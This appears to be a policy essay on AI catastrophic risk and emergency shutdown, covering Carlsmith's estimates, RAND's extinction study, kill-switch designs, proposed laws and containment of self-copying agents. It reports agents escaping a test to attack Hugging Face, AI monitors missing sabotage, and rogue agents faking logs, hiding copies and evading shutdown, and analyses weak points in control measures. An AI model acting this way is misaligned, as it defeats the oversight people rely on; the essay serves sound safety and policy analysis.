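Carlsmith is right to multiply his estimates, because they are conditional. The dispute is over whether anybody can make such estimates well. Carlsmith tried to check his by rewriting the argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. This is weak confirmation, as he more or less admits, because he already knew his first answer. He also replies that a shorter argument has the opposite fault, because it can hide how many separate things must happen. His total leaves out catastrophes that don't follow his six steps, so he regards it as a lower bound.

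Small changes to the estimates change the total a lot. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points increases the total from 5% to 12%, and lowering each by ten points reduces it to about 2%. Carlsmith's low and high guesses gave a range from about 1% to 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also worried that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already concerned about it. The argument is therefore much more useful for finding where people disagree than for estimating the risk.

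Carlsmith's conclusion is about permanent disempowerment, which he counts as existential because it would probably keep humanity from achieving most of what it could have. Swoboda and colleagues say his scenario ultimately leads to extinction, but none of his premises requires anyone to die.

### Whether an AI system could kill everyone

In 2025, RAND, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, separately examined whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, were sceptical of the danger. They set out to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

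They asked only whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone, and left aside whether it would try. A disaster that left a few thousand survivors didn't count, since that might be enough to revive the species. This is a very demanding standard. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. (They would be scattered, so it isn't obvious that they would manage to find each other and recover, but they would not be extinct.)

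The team considered three threats:

- **Nuclear war** would probably not be enough. Even if a system could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors.
- **Disease** was a plausible route to extinction. The main difficulty for the attacker would be that some communities would isolate themselves, and it would have to reach them too.
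- **Climate change** from carbon dioxide would not make the whole planet uninhabitable. Far more powerful greenhouse gases could, but someone would have to make them on an industrial scale without being stopped.

Vermeer's team concluded that extinction would be immensely difficult but not impossible. To cause it, an AI system would have to adopt extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society had collapsed. The last requirement is a serious obstacle, because the people the system was killing would include those who ran its power stations.

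A system may not have to aim at extinction to cause it. Carlsmith's list of ways an AI system could destroy humanity includes "sufficient indifference" to the conditions people need to live, such as food, water and a habitable climate. A system with enormous industrial power might ruin those conditions while pursuing something else, as people have wiped out other species without meaning to. Vermeer writes that none of the three scenarios the team studied could happen by accident. That is probably true, since all three would take a sustained effort to reach the last survivors. Accidental extinction is harder to rule out in a world where machines already control most of the industry.

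The study also covers only dangers that people already understand. A system much more capable than people might find another, though it is hard to estimate how likely this is. Vermeer doesn't think the risk justifies stopping AI development, because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and monitoring more closely for new diseases, which would make people safer whether or not AI was the threat.

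### How the requirements differ by outcome

A permanent loss of control requires much more than a very harmful but temporary one, and extinction requires still more. The table compares these three outcomes for a system that actively opposes people.

| Condition | Costly loss of control | Permanent disempowerment | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Days or weeks may be enough | Years, with changing tactics | Long enough to finish after society collapses |
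| Goals | Any conflicting goal, or a malfunction | Goals that last and that people can't change | Killing everyone, or indifference to whether they live |
| Access | The internet and poorly protected computers | Important institutions and infrastructure | The means to kill on a global scale |
| Survival | Long enough to make removal expensive | Indefinite, against organised opposition | Without people to run power and repairs |
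| Resources | Modest, and possibly stolen | Enough to compete with governments | Enough to reach isolated survivors |
| Physical power | Little or none | Enough to deter or defeat a response | Control of weapons or heavy industry |
| Human failure | A slow response | A failure that people can never reverse | A failure to protect even small groups |

The agents of July 2026 briefly met some of the conditions in the first column, in a weak form. They had conflicting goals and access, and people responded slowly, but the agents weren't hard to remove once discovered. The gap between this and a damaging loss of control looks fairly small. The gap to the second column is much larger, because a system would have to keep winning against people who knew about it and had strong reasons to cooperate with each other.

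Gradual disempowerment would be an easier route to the second outcome, because no AI system would need to hide, copy itself or defeat anybody. Of the conditions in the table, only human failure would still be necessary, so evidence that current models are bad at escaping has little bearing on this route.

Extinction usually comes last in such a sequence, but a disease could kill everyone before any AI system had established lasting control. The system would then have to operate without people immediately. RAND's team thought a system would need this ability to complete human extinction, and no present system has it.

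### The checkpoints argument

Many people doubt that the chain of conditions could ever be completed, since people would have an opportunity to break it at almost every link. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument. In outline:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints. They would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have access to terrible weapons, and then fail to switch it off.
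2. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
3. So people can prevent the catastrophe by making good decisions.

The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice a machine was trying to kill them and turn it off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though mainly from people misusing AI. The most detailed argument of the three is in a 2023 article for the magazine Noema by the AI researcher Blake Richards and three colleagues. They argue that AI depends on people for energy, chips and data centres, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive, just as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy, which they think is still far off.

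Swoboda and colleagues reply that most of these checkpoints come too late. By definition, a superintelligence would be better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking. It could make money in financial markets, break into computer systems, and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to shut it down. It might also become so entangled with banks and power grids that switching it off would do great damage.

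The argument that a more intelligent system could escape human control is stronger for hacking and persuasion than for physical dependence on people. Superior intelligence doesn't by itself provide a chip factory, and building one takes time however clever the builder is. Carlsmith warns against confusing a system that is better than people with one that can do anything physically possible. If chips wear out and only people can replace them, people keep some power over even a very capable system.

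But that power is useful only if people know they should use it and can act together. A superintelligence could buy electricity like any other customer, and power station workers might not know they were supplying it. The comparison with plants is also less comforting than Richards and his colleagues intend, because people preserve the crops they depend on but still control them. A system that depended on people would have a reason not to kill them, at least until it could replace them, but its dependence would give it no reason to let them govern themselves.

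Swoboda and colleagues are more hopeful about the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence. Stopping there requires people to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and agree not to. The danger is hard to recognise because new abilities sometimes appear in models without warning. Agreement is also hard to reach, as in 2023, when no leading company agreed to the pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for.

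The July attack tested the checkpoints that should work best, those that apply while AI systems are still less capable than people overall. Shutdown worked once OpenAI tried it. Restricting access failed because the barrier around the agents had holes. Schmidt's assumption that people would notice held up worst, because OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents had attacked another company. A checkpoint is already unreliable if a system can get past it without being superintelligent. Open-weight models also weaken the shutdown checkpoint.

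There may also be no clear point at which AI becomes superintelligent. AI systems' abilities are uneven, so the checkpoints could fail one at a time. Those that depend on noticing an attack or keeping a system out of other computers would probably fail first, and those that depend on human labour would last longest. But companies are removing the labour checkpoints for ordinary business reasons, because each power station or chip factory they automate leaves fewer workers who could refuse to keep a dangerous system running.

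## Emergency shutdown mechanisms and who may order their use

A kill switch is any prepared means of quickly halting an AI system or cutting off what it needs to act. A leading model runs on many computers at once, so no single switch stops them all. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes switches at many points, from the chips and buildings a system needs to the software and internet connections through which it acts. Each switch has an owner, who may not be the company that made the model. In an emergency, somebody has to work out which switch would help, find its owner, and persuade or order that owner to use it.

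### Seven kinds of switch

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) sets out a six-step ladder of responses for stopping a system that has escaped its operator. The table draws on that ladder and on the paper's examples.

| Level | Who holds the switch | What it stops | What else it stops | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and credentials | The AI company, or whoever issued the passwords and keys | One customer or agent | That customer's honest work | The agent has credentials nobody knows about |
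| Application | The firm whose software turns the model into an agent | The agent's use of its tools | Other people's use of the same product | Someone connects the model to different software |
| Model service | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | All requests to that model | Every customer's use of it | Copies run on machines the company doesn't control |
| Network | Internet providers and data-centre operators | Traffic to and from chosen addresses | Other services at those addresses | Somebody misses one route |
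| Chip | The cloud or data-centre operator | Work on particular chips | Other jobs on the same chips | The work moves to other chips |
| Data centre | The site's operator | Everything on the site | Every other tenant's work | The operator refuses, doesn't answer or has lost control too |
| Power | The utility or grid operator | Everything without backup power | Possibly other customers nearby | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

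The same kind of switch can be narrow or very broad. A network switch, for example, could block one internet address or cut the connections between thousands of them, and only the second is likely to cut off a hospital by accident. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that broader action tends to do more collateral damage, so it needs a more serious incident to justify it.

Cutting the power is one of the worst ways to shut down an AI system, though it is usually the first that people think of. Colgan and colleagues rank it last among their shutdown options because it is the least precise and the most expensive. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do it both quickly and legally. If a company refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts. Even if the power were cut, data centres might keep running on backup power, as they did in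 two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. Cutting power could still help against a moderately dangerous system on identified hardware, but it would be almost useless against one that could move to new computers faster than people could find it and issue an order.

The seven levels are not seven separate chances of success, because several could fail for the same reason. Colgan and colleagues note that a capable system could deceive the staff who would order a shutdown, send them false monitoring data, or take over the computers that would carry out the order. One stolen administrator password might disable several switches at once. If five switches each failed one time in ten for unrelated reasons, all five would fail together only once in 100,000 times, but a shared cause would make that more likely.

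### How a refinery shuts down

Refineries and chemical plants have had emergency shutdown systems for decades, and Feldgoise and colleagues use them as a model for how a kill switch works. A sensor measures a condition such as pressure. When the reading passes a limit that engineers chose in advance, a controller closes the valves or stops the feed without waiting for anyone to decide.

Emergency shutdown works in an industrial plant because the engineers know where the plant is, which readings mean danger, and what state it should end up in. AI developers often know none of these things about an agent that has left its test environment. OpenAI's staff saw several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, but they were signs like odd network traffic, which somebody had to interpret. An agent may also try to make its behavior look normal, which pressure in a plant can't do.

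One industrial practice that carries over quite well is keeping the emergency system separate from the ordinary controls. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They might have been able to switch off a shutdown program that relied on the same service or passwords.

### What AI companies have set up

After the July attack, OpenAI began requiring staff who respond to an alarm to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

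This is a bigger change than it sounds, because responders who are unsure must now stop the agents, whereas in June the people on call let suspicious activity continue. Half an hour is also much shorter than the five and a half hours responders took in July, but the agents could still take about 150 actions in that time at their average rate during the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's longer-term aim is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Whether this is wise depends on what the software can shut down. If a shutdown costs *C* and would certainly prevent damage of *D* if the danger is real, it is worth ordering when the chance of real danger is higher than *C*/*D*. With $1 billion of damage at stake, stopping a test run that costs $10,000 to restart makes sense if that chance is above one in 100,000. Cutting off a popular model around the world might cost $200 million,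 so the chance would have to be above one in five, or two in five if the shutdown had only an even chance of working. These numbers are invented, but the difference between them is a reason to let software halt single runs freely while people decide whether to withdraw a whole service.

Any automatic shutdown also depends on the monitor that triggers it. Anthropic has concentrated on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage, and the results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model now several versions old, were not encouraging. Its testers designed 40 simulated attacks and ran the monitor on each of them ten times. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time, so even a perfect switch that relied on it would not have stopped those 20. METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has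 fixed.

MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, now sells companies an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an AI agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account. The switch blocks the credentials that the agent needs. MuleSoft promises that the shutdown holds even if the agent tries to get around it. That is probably true for credentials that the product manages, but less likely if the agent has found a password somewhere else.

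### Chips that need a licence

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, proposed building a shutdown switch into AI chips. According to Axios, an advanced AI chip would run only with a valid "operating license" and would stop when it expired, regardless of the agent's goals or its owner's wishes. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a similar scheme, in which a small extra processor holds a cryptographic certificate that a regulator periodically renews. The chip might also disable itself if anyone tampered with it.

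The length of each licence affects how long an escaped system could keep running. With a 30-day licence, a system that escapes the day after renewal could have 29 days left, unless the regulator can still reach the chip to revoke the licence. A one-hour licence would stop the system within the hour, but every AI chip in the world would then need a constant working connection to the regulator, and an hour-long fault at the regulator's end would halt all of them.

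The licence also applies to a chip rather than to the dangerous program, so the regulator would have to know which chips the program was running on or else refuse licences to thousands of innocent users. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists some controls that might help, including measurements taken from outside a data centre to classify the work inside. It also suggests limiting the connections between chips. A large model needs many chips that exchange data quickly, so these limits could prevent the most demanding work without switching anything off.

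Some of the strongest objections to building kill switches into chips are commercial. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, argued that they would be expensive for American chipmakers and raise the cost of computing everywhere. Customers at home and abroad would also worry that the US government could shut down their computers at will. This worry is reasonable, since the switches are meant to make remote shutdown possible. Buyers could turn to unlicensed chips from elsewhere, which is why the Center for a New American Security thinks that countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build the mechanism into all of them. Chips already in use would still be a problem for years. Some versions of the technology exist today, but the think tank accepts that they would need strengthening against a determined attacker.

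### Choosing a switch in two invented cases

Feldgoise and colleagues suggest questions for anyone about to order a shutdown. Where is the incident coming from? What is the least disruptive way to halt it? Who owns the switch that would do this, and how can officials contact them? How will anyone check that the shutdown worked?

Suppose a criminal pays for access to a hosted model and uses it to break into the computers of medical clinics. The developer can see from its own records which account is sending the requests. The least disruptive way to cut off the criminal's access is to suspend that account and cancel its keys, which the developer can do within minutes and without asking anybody. Other customers are not affected. The developer can then ask the clinics whether the attacks have stopped.

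The alternatives are all worse. A block on the criminal's internet address is easy to evade and may also affect other people who share the address. Disconnecting a chip would achieve little, because a hosted service can usually send the next request to another one. If the criminal kept returning under new names, the developer could block the pattern of use or restrict hacking tasks to customers whose identity it had checked. The developer would have a reason to suspend the whole model only if all these measures failed and the damage was very large.

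Now suppose the clinics report the same attacks, but the developer finds no match in its records. The attacks come from an agent that runs on a copied model, using a rented machine the developer doesn't know about. Suspending accounts would not stop the agent, and neither would shutting down the developer's entire service, which would also cut off every customer.

In this case, the clinics can take the first useful step by cancelling the passwords that the agent has stolen, as Hugging Face did in July. This limits the damage but leaves the agent running, so investigators then have to trace the traffic or payments to the machine it runs on. The least disruptive way to stop the agent is then for the hosting company to suspend that one rented machine and keep a copy of its contents as evidence. If the company doesn't respond, internet providers could block the machine's address, and after that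 somebody would have to shut down part of the building. Cancelling the passwords too early might prompt the agent to move, but waiting leaves the clinics exposed during the search.

Colgan and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, creates new credentials for itself, and gives the firm false logs that make everything look normal. The developer of the original model has no control over the adapted agent or the hardware. Someone at the data centre would have to disconnect the firm's machines while the firm, misled by the logs, insisted that nothing was wrong. A court could order the disconnection, but that would take time.

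Both cases assume that the agent is in one place. If it has copied itself to many places, responders need something closer to a national containment effort than an off switch.

### Public weights and essential services

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, so a developer that publishes them gives up the most convenient way to shut the model down. Shutdowns at the level of networks, chips, data centres and power still work on other people's copies, but only on machines that somebody has found, and each machine may have a different owner in a different country.

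When a developer does control its model, shutting it down is more often difficult because too many people depend on it. The American government ordered a very broad suspension in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter citing national security. The letter told the company to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everybody. The two models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

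The government had asked for a fairly narrow shutdown, but Anthropic had no way to limit it that precisely, so the shutdown was global. This problem looks solvable, at least for companies that prepare. Customers could also switch to other models in June, since the order covered only two. An order that covered several companies at once would leave a hospital or a bank with far fewer alternatives.

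An obvious precaution is to prepare a backup in advance, such as an earlier version of the same model, though that version may share the fault that caused the emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, gives dull advice that is probably among the most useful in the debate. It recommends that every organisation write down how to disable each important AI system, who can do it, how long it takes and what else breaks, and then hold a drill.

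### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It covers companies that offer an AI system as a service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Developing the system must also have required more than $100 million of computing power. Those companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely.

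The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a company to do any of this once a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event count, provided that they happen outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage
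- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second requires a minimum level of harm. Under a literal reading, a coding agent that cheats on a customer's tests is pursuing an unintended goal and so could trigger emergency powers. The main protection against this is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

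The trigger is also oddly narrow. The attack on Hugging Face began in a structured test, so the trigger might not cover it. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents reached another company's servers, but the bill doesn't settle the point. Most of the agents also ran a research model that OpenAI had never offered to anybody, which the bill might not cover at all. The department could fix this when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do every year.

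A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. No answer from the Secretary within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The maximum daily penalty equals more than two weeks' revenue for the smallest company covered and one day's revenue for a company that earns $7.3 billion a year from its AI.

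Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) emphasises that companies could slow down or suspend a system instead of shutting it off. The bill encourages this by directing the department to consider graduated measures and the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure. As of mid-November, the bill was still a proposal.

Feldgoise and colleagues mention two other federal proposals for mandatory kill switches, Senate bill 5417 and a bill from Representative Kean. On 19 November, Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published the outline of a SAFE AI Act. Bureau of AI reports that the act would include targeted emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". None of these proposals is law.

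### California's order and what followed

California has gone further in public, though it hasn't passed a shutdown law either. On 18 September Governor Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which required a state agency to report by 16 November on whether several changes to the law were feasible and likely to work. One was to require a kill switch for the most advanced models and regular checks by an independent organisation that the switch worked. The order itself didn't give anyone the power to switch anything off, although headlines called it a kill-switch order. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, points out that the kill-switch proposal revived part of a bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

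The state published its recommendations on 18 November, two days after they were due to the governor. They go beyond a switch controlled by companies by letting state officials order an immediate shutdown. This power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's order N-9-26 | California's recommendations |
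|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident | None | An emergency in which the company won't act |
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Nobody | State officials |
| Scope | Large commercial AI services | A study of possible laws | AI models that officials consider dangerous |
| Appeal | To the Secretary, then a federal court | Not needed | For legislators to decide |
| Status in early December 2026 | A proposal in Congress | In force, with the study finished | Not yet a bill |

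Companies would have to show that they could shut down their models, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours. California now allows 15 days, as would the federal bill. The shorter deadline matters because officials can't order a company to stop something they haven't heard about. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, lasted less than three days, so it could have ended well before a 15-day deadline.

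Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law", and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) also reports that Newsom wants Congress to adopt the framework, or at least treat it as a minimum. Even if a state law passes quickly, enforcement might have to wait, because Newsom's order gives the state until May 2027 to publish the application rules for the organisations that would check the switches. Those organisations will need some independence from the companies, which currently choose and pay their auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. The recommendations suggest that state officials might assign the auditors instead.

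Colgan and colleagues complained in October that such proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. California's demand for demonstrations partly addresses this complaint. But neither the federal bill nor the recommendations would do much about an agent running on a small hosting company's machine, as in the case of the clinics. That company probably earns far less than $500 million from AI, and the developer could demonstrate a switch that works perfectly but doesn't control the machine running the agent.

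### Error and abuse

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers want kill switches but have left it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. The order to Anthropic in June shows why these three questions matter. A trade department issued the order, which shut off far more than it targeted, and Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible but the facts "murky".

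Officials could easily make an honest mistake. When Hugging Face locked out its attackers on 13 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents they were. A government acting that day would have had to guess, or shut down several companies to be sure of including the right one. Defenders of emergency powers can answer that a shutdown is reversible and a catastrophe may not be. The Kill Switch Act would require the company to preserve its weights and records so that it could restart the model after a false alarm. This is a good answer for a shutdown of a few hours, but a weaker one for a shutdown of 18 days if patients or payments depend on the model.

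Abuse is the more troubling possibility, because a government could use a safety power to punish a company it disliked or help that company's rivals. The Kill Switch Act contains some protection, including court review and a report to Congress on every order. But an order would stay in force during an appeal, and the bill sets no expiry date for orders. An order that lapsed after a few days unless a judge renewed it would be harder to misuse and still leave time to deal with a real emergency.

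Another worry is that the switch itself would attract attackers. An article in CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while guaranteeing the government access. A year later researchers found a flaw that let other people exploit the same access. The article calls the comparison imperfect, and it is weaker than it looks, because the bill doesn't require a technical back door for the government. Officials could audit a company, inspect its premises and subpoena its documents, but to shut down a system they would order the company to use its own controls, most of which it needs anyway to deal with criminals and customers who don't pay. Chips that need a licence from a regulator are much more like the Clipper Chip, since anyone who stole the regulator's keys could stop computers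 around the world.

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further in its opposition. It opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it, and treats this as science fiction. That scenario is no longer very far-fetched, given what OpenAI's agents did to its internal service in July. The risk of a lockout is a reason to keep the switch out of the system's reach, and a law that requires a switch doesn't guarantee that.

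The best reply to fears that a shutdown law would be abused is that the government already has a kill switch. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), summarising Rozenshtein's argument, describes an enormous power with no coherent legal framework for when or by what standard to use it. A law with a defined trigger and a right of appeal would be an improvement. However, the Kill Switch Act would add a new power without limiting the old one, so an official who found its safeguards inconvenient could use export controls instead.

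## Containing a system that has spread beyond its operator

An off switch does little against a system whose copies run on many machines with many owners. Suppose the agent that attacked the medical clinics had copied itself to 1,000 rented and hijacked computers in several countries before anyone traced it. Responders would have to notice the problem (detection) and work out what it was (verification). They would then have to stop the copies from acting and spreading (containment), remove or disable them so that it was safe to lift the restrictions (threat neutralisation), and repair the damage (recovery).

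Gruetzemacher sets out this sequence, which closely follows the one security teams already use for ordinary cyberattacks. The paper covers the later steps but leaves out detection and verification, the steps that went worst for OpenAI in July 2026.

### Detection and verification

If an out-of-control AI system broke into several clinics, each would see one small break-in and might never hear about the others. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Under one of them, incidents that share a cause are assessed together, as European rules already require financial firms to do with computer failures. When they applied the criteria to ten incidents, they found that five warranted international coordination, two warranted an alert and three warranted neither. The only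 loss-of-control case, which involved a misaligned autonomous agent, warranted an alert.

Gomez and colleagues also found that existing laws often apply only after harm has occurred. Under California's Senate Bill 53, the escape or theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer might see the weights leave its network and never learn what happened next. The World Health Organization's stricter rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. The same approach would suit escaped weights, because the developer can observe the escape as it happens and reporting is far less burdensome than a shutdown.

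Verification means finding out whether an AI system is responsible for an incident, whether anyone is directing it, and where it is running. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits and that nobody told it to take. If a hacker tricked the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies would not treat the agent's actions as the primary cause.

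The distinction is sensible because arresting the hacker might solve the second problem but not the first. But the two could look identical from a clinic's computers. The guidance is mainly for companies that train and test agents, which have the records to tell the difference. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

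### What containment would shut down

Gruetzemacher proposes containing a system by taking away what it needs to run. The paper lists five kinds of infrastructure, roughly from least to most harmful to shut down: data centres, networks, robots, production and power. A system would need all five to operate worldwide, though it might need fewer to keep running in one region. Robots and factories matter mostly to a system that has to last for years, because chips wear out. The agent in the clinics needs only computers, a connection and electricity.

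How much responders may shut down depends on the incident's severity. Gruetzemacher proposes three severity classes, each with different measures for adversarial and accidental losses of control.

| Class | Limit on the response | Against an adversary | After an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI sent against the rogue AI | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points at which a human must approve |
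| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up a national network |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdown of power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting cross-border links |

The clinics' agent was a Class 0 problem when it ran on one rented machine. With 1,000 copies, it is probably Class 1. Gruetzemacher expects a large jump between the two classes, because a system that has left one data centre is unlikely to be in only two or three others. This is a strong reason to act in the short period after a system escapes, before it has made backups.

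Class 1 measures work only if the authorities can reach the computers the system depends on. They can order a cloud company to stop renting out machines, but they can't easily do anything about a hijacked computer in somebody's home.

Class 2 would be a disaster in itself. Gruetzemacher thinks it would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water, and would reserve it for cases where people are about to lose control of their future. It also requires extremely confident verification, which Gruetzemacher admits responders may not get quickly. A government could therefore have to decide whether to use its most destructive option with very little time to check the facts.

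Gruetzemacher suggests a threshold for moving up a class that roughly equals the damage the containment measures would do. This is a reasonable way to keep the response in proportion, but waiting until the incident has already done that much harm would be a mistake, because if a system is spreading quickly, most of the damage may still be to come.

### Circuit breakers and escalation

A circuit breaker is an intervention set up in advance that halts activity automatically and can be reset quickly. American stock exchanges stop trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings pass a safety limit. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidental losses of control, which usually end once somebody cuts the connection causing them.

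Gruetzemacher recommends escalation against an adversary, because an adversary could wait for the restart. Escalation is a planned series of increasingly severe steps. People order each step deliberately, more severe steps need approval from more senior officials, and each step stays in force until somebody has verified that the danger is over. Automatic resets would be reckless here, and automatic Class 2 shutdowns usually would be too, because a false alarm could cut off a country's electricity.

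Circuit breakers are also easier to prepare than escalation. Companies and regulators could install them now with fairly little political opposition, since the public already accepts them in markets and power grids. Escalation requires governments to decide in advance who may shut down networks or power stations, and few politicians want to debate that before an emergency.

Gruetzemacher borrows the idea of escalation from nuclear strategy, where a mild first step gives the opponent a chance to back down. A program that is copying itself may have no reason to back down, and a mild first step could show it what the defenders can do. Gruetzemacher accepts that the steps here serve mainly to keep the response proportionate and properly authorised. Those are good reasons to have steps, but responders can still start with a stronger one if the evidence already justifies it.

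Responders will often not know at first whether an incident is an accident or an attack. If they treat an accident as an attack, the shutdown will last longer than necessary, and the opposite mistake gives an adversary another chance. A sensible compromise is to halt activity automatically but require a person to approve the restart. Gruetzemacher also suggests restarting computers in a "safe mode" so that people can examine them before they return to normal work.

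A breaker should also fail safely, disconnecting the system if somebody tampers with it. This is the right default for a data centre running AI agents, but on a national network it would let anyone cause a communications blackout by damaging the breaker.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how containment can fail even while responders are removing copies. The rates here are invented. Suppose that copies multiply at a rate of 0.10 an hour, so that 100 copies make about ten more in an hour, and that responders remove them at a rate of 0.08 an hour. If there are *N*₀ copies at the start, the average number after *t* hours is

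*N* = *N*₀ × e^((copying rate − removal rate) × *t*)

The net growth rate is 0.02 an hour, so the number of copies doubles in about 35 hours (0.693 ÷ 0.02). With 1,000 copies running, responders would be removing 80 an hour, and the total would still grow by about 20 an hour.

| Copying rate | Removal rate | What happens to 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.08 | They double in about 35 hours |
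| 0.10 | 0.12 | About one is left after 14 days |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | About one is left after 5 days |

Raising the removal rate from 0.08 to 0.12 turns growth into slow decline. Slowing the copying works better, for instance by blocking the connections through which the agent reaches new machines. This is a reason to contain a system before trying to remove every copy. But responders may need the same connections to find and remove the copies.

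In this model, if nobody removes any copies while officials verify what is happening, the number of copies grows about elevenfold in a day. At the rates in the table's second row, undoing that day's growth then takes five days. So it makes sense to take easy, reversible measures, such as cancelling stolen passwords, before verification is complete.

The estimate of about one copy left after 14 days is also only an average. If each copy spreads or disappears by chance, independently of the others, there is roughly an 85% chance that none are left by then and a 15% chance that several are. Responders would see no activity if none are left, and perhaps very little if several are.

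The model leaves out a great deal. Copying would slow down as the agent ran out of suitable computers. Removal would slow down too, because the last few copies are likely to be the best hidden. An adversarial system might also adapt to the defenders' methods. Finally, the model measures the number of copies, not the harm they do, and one copy with the passwords to a power station could do more harm than 999 that send spam.

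### Why stopping the system is not enough

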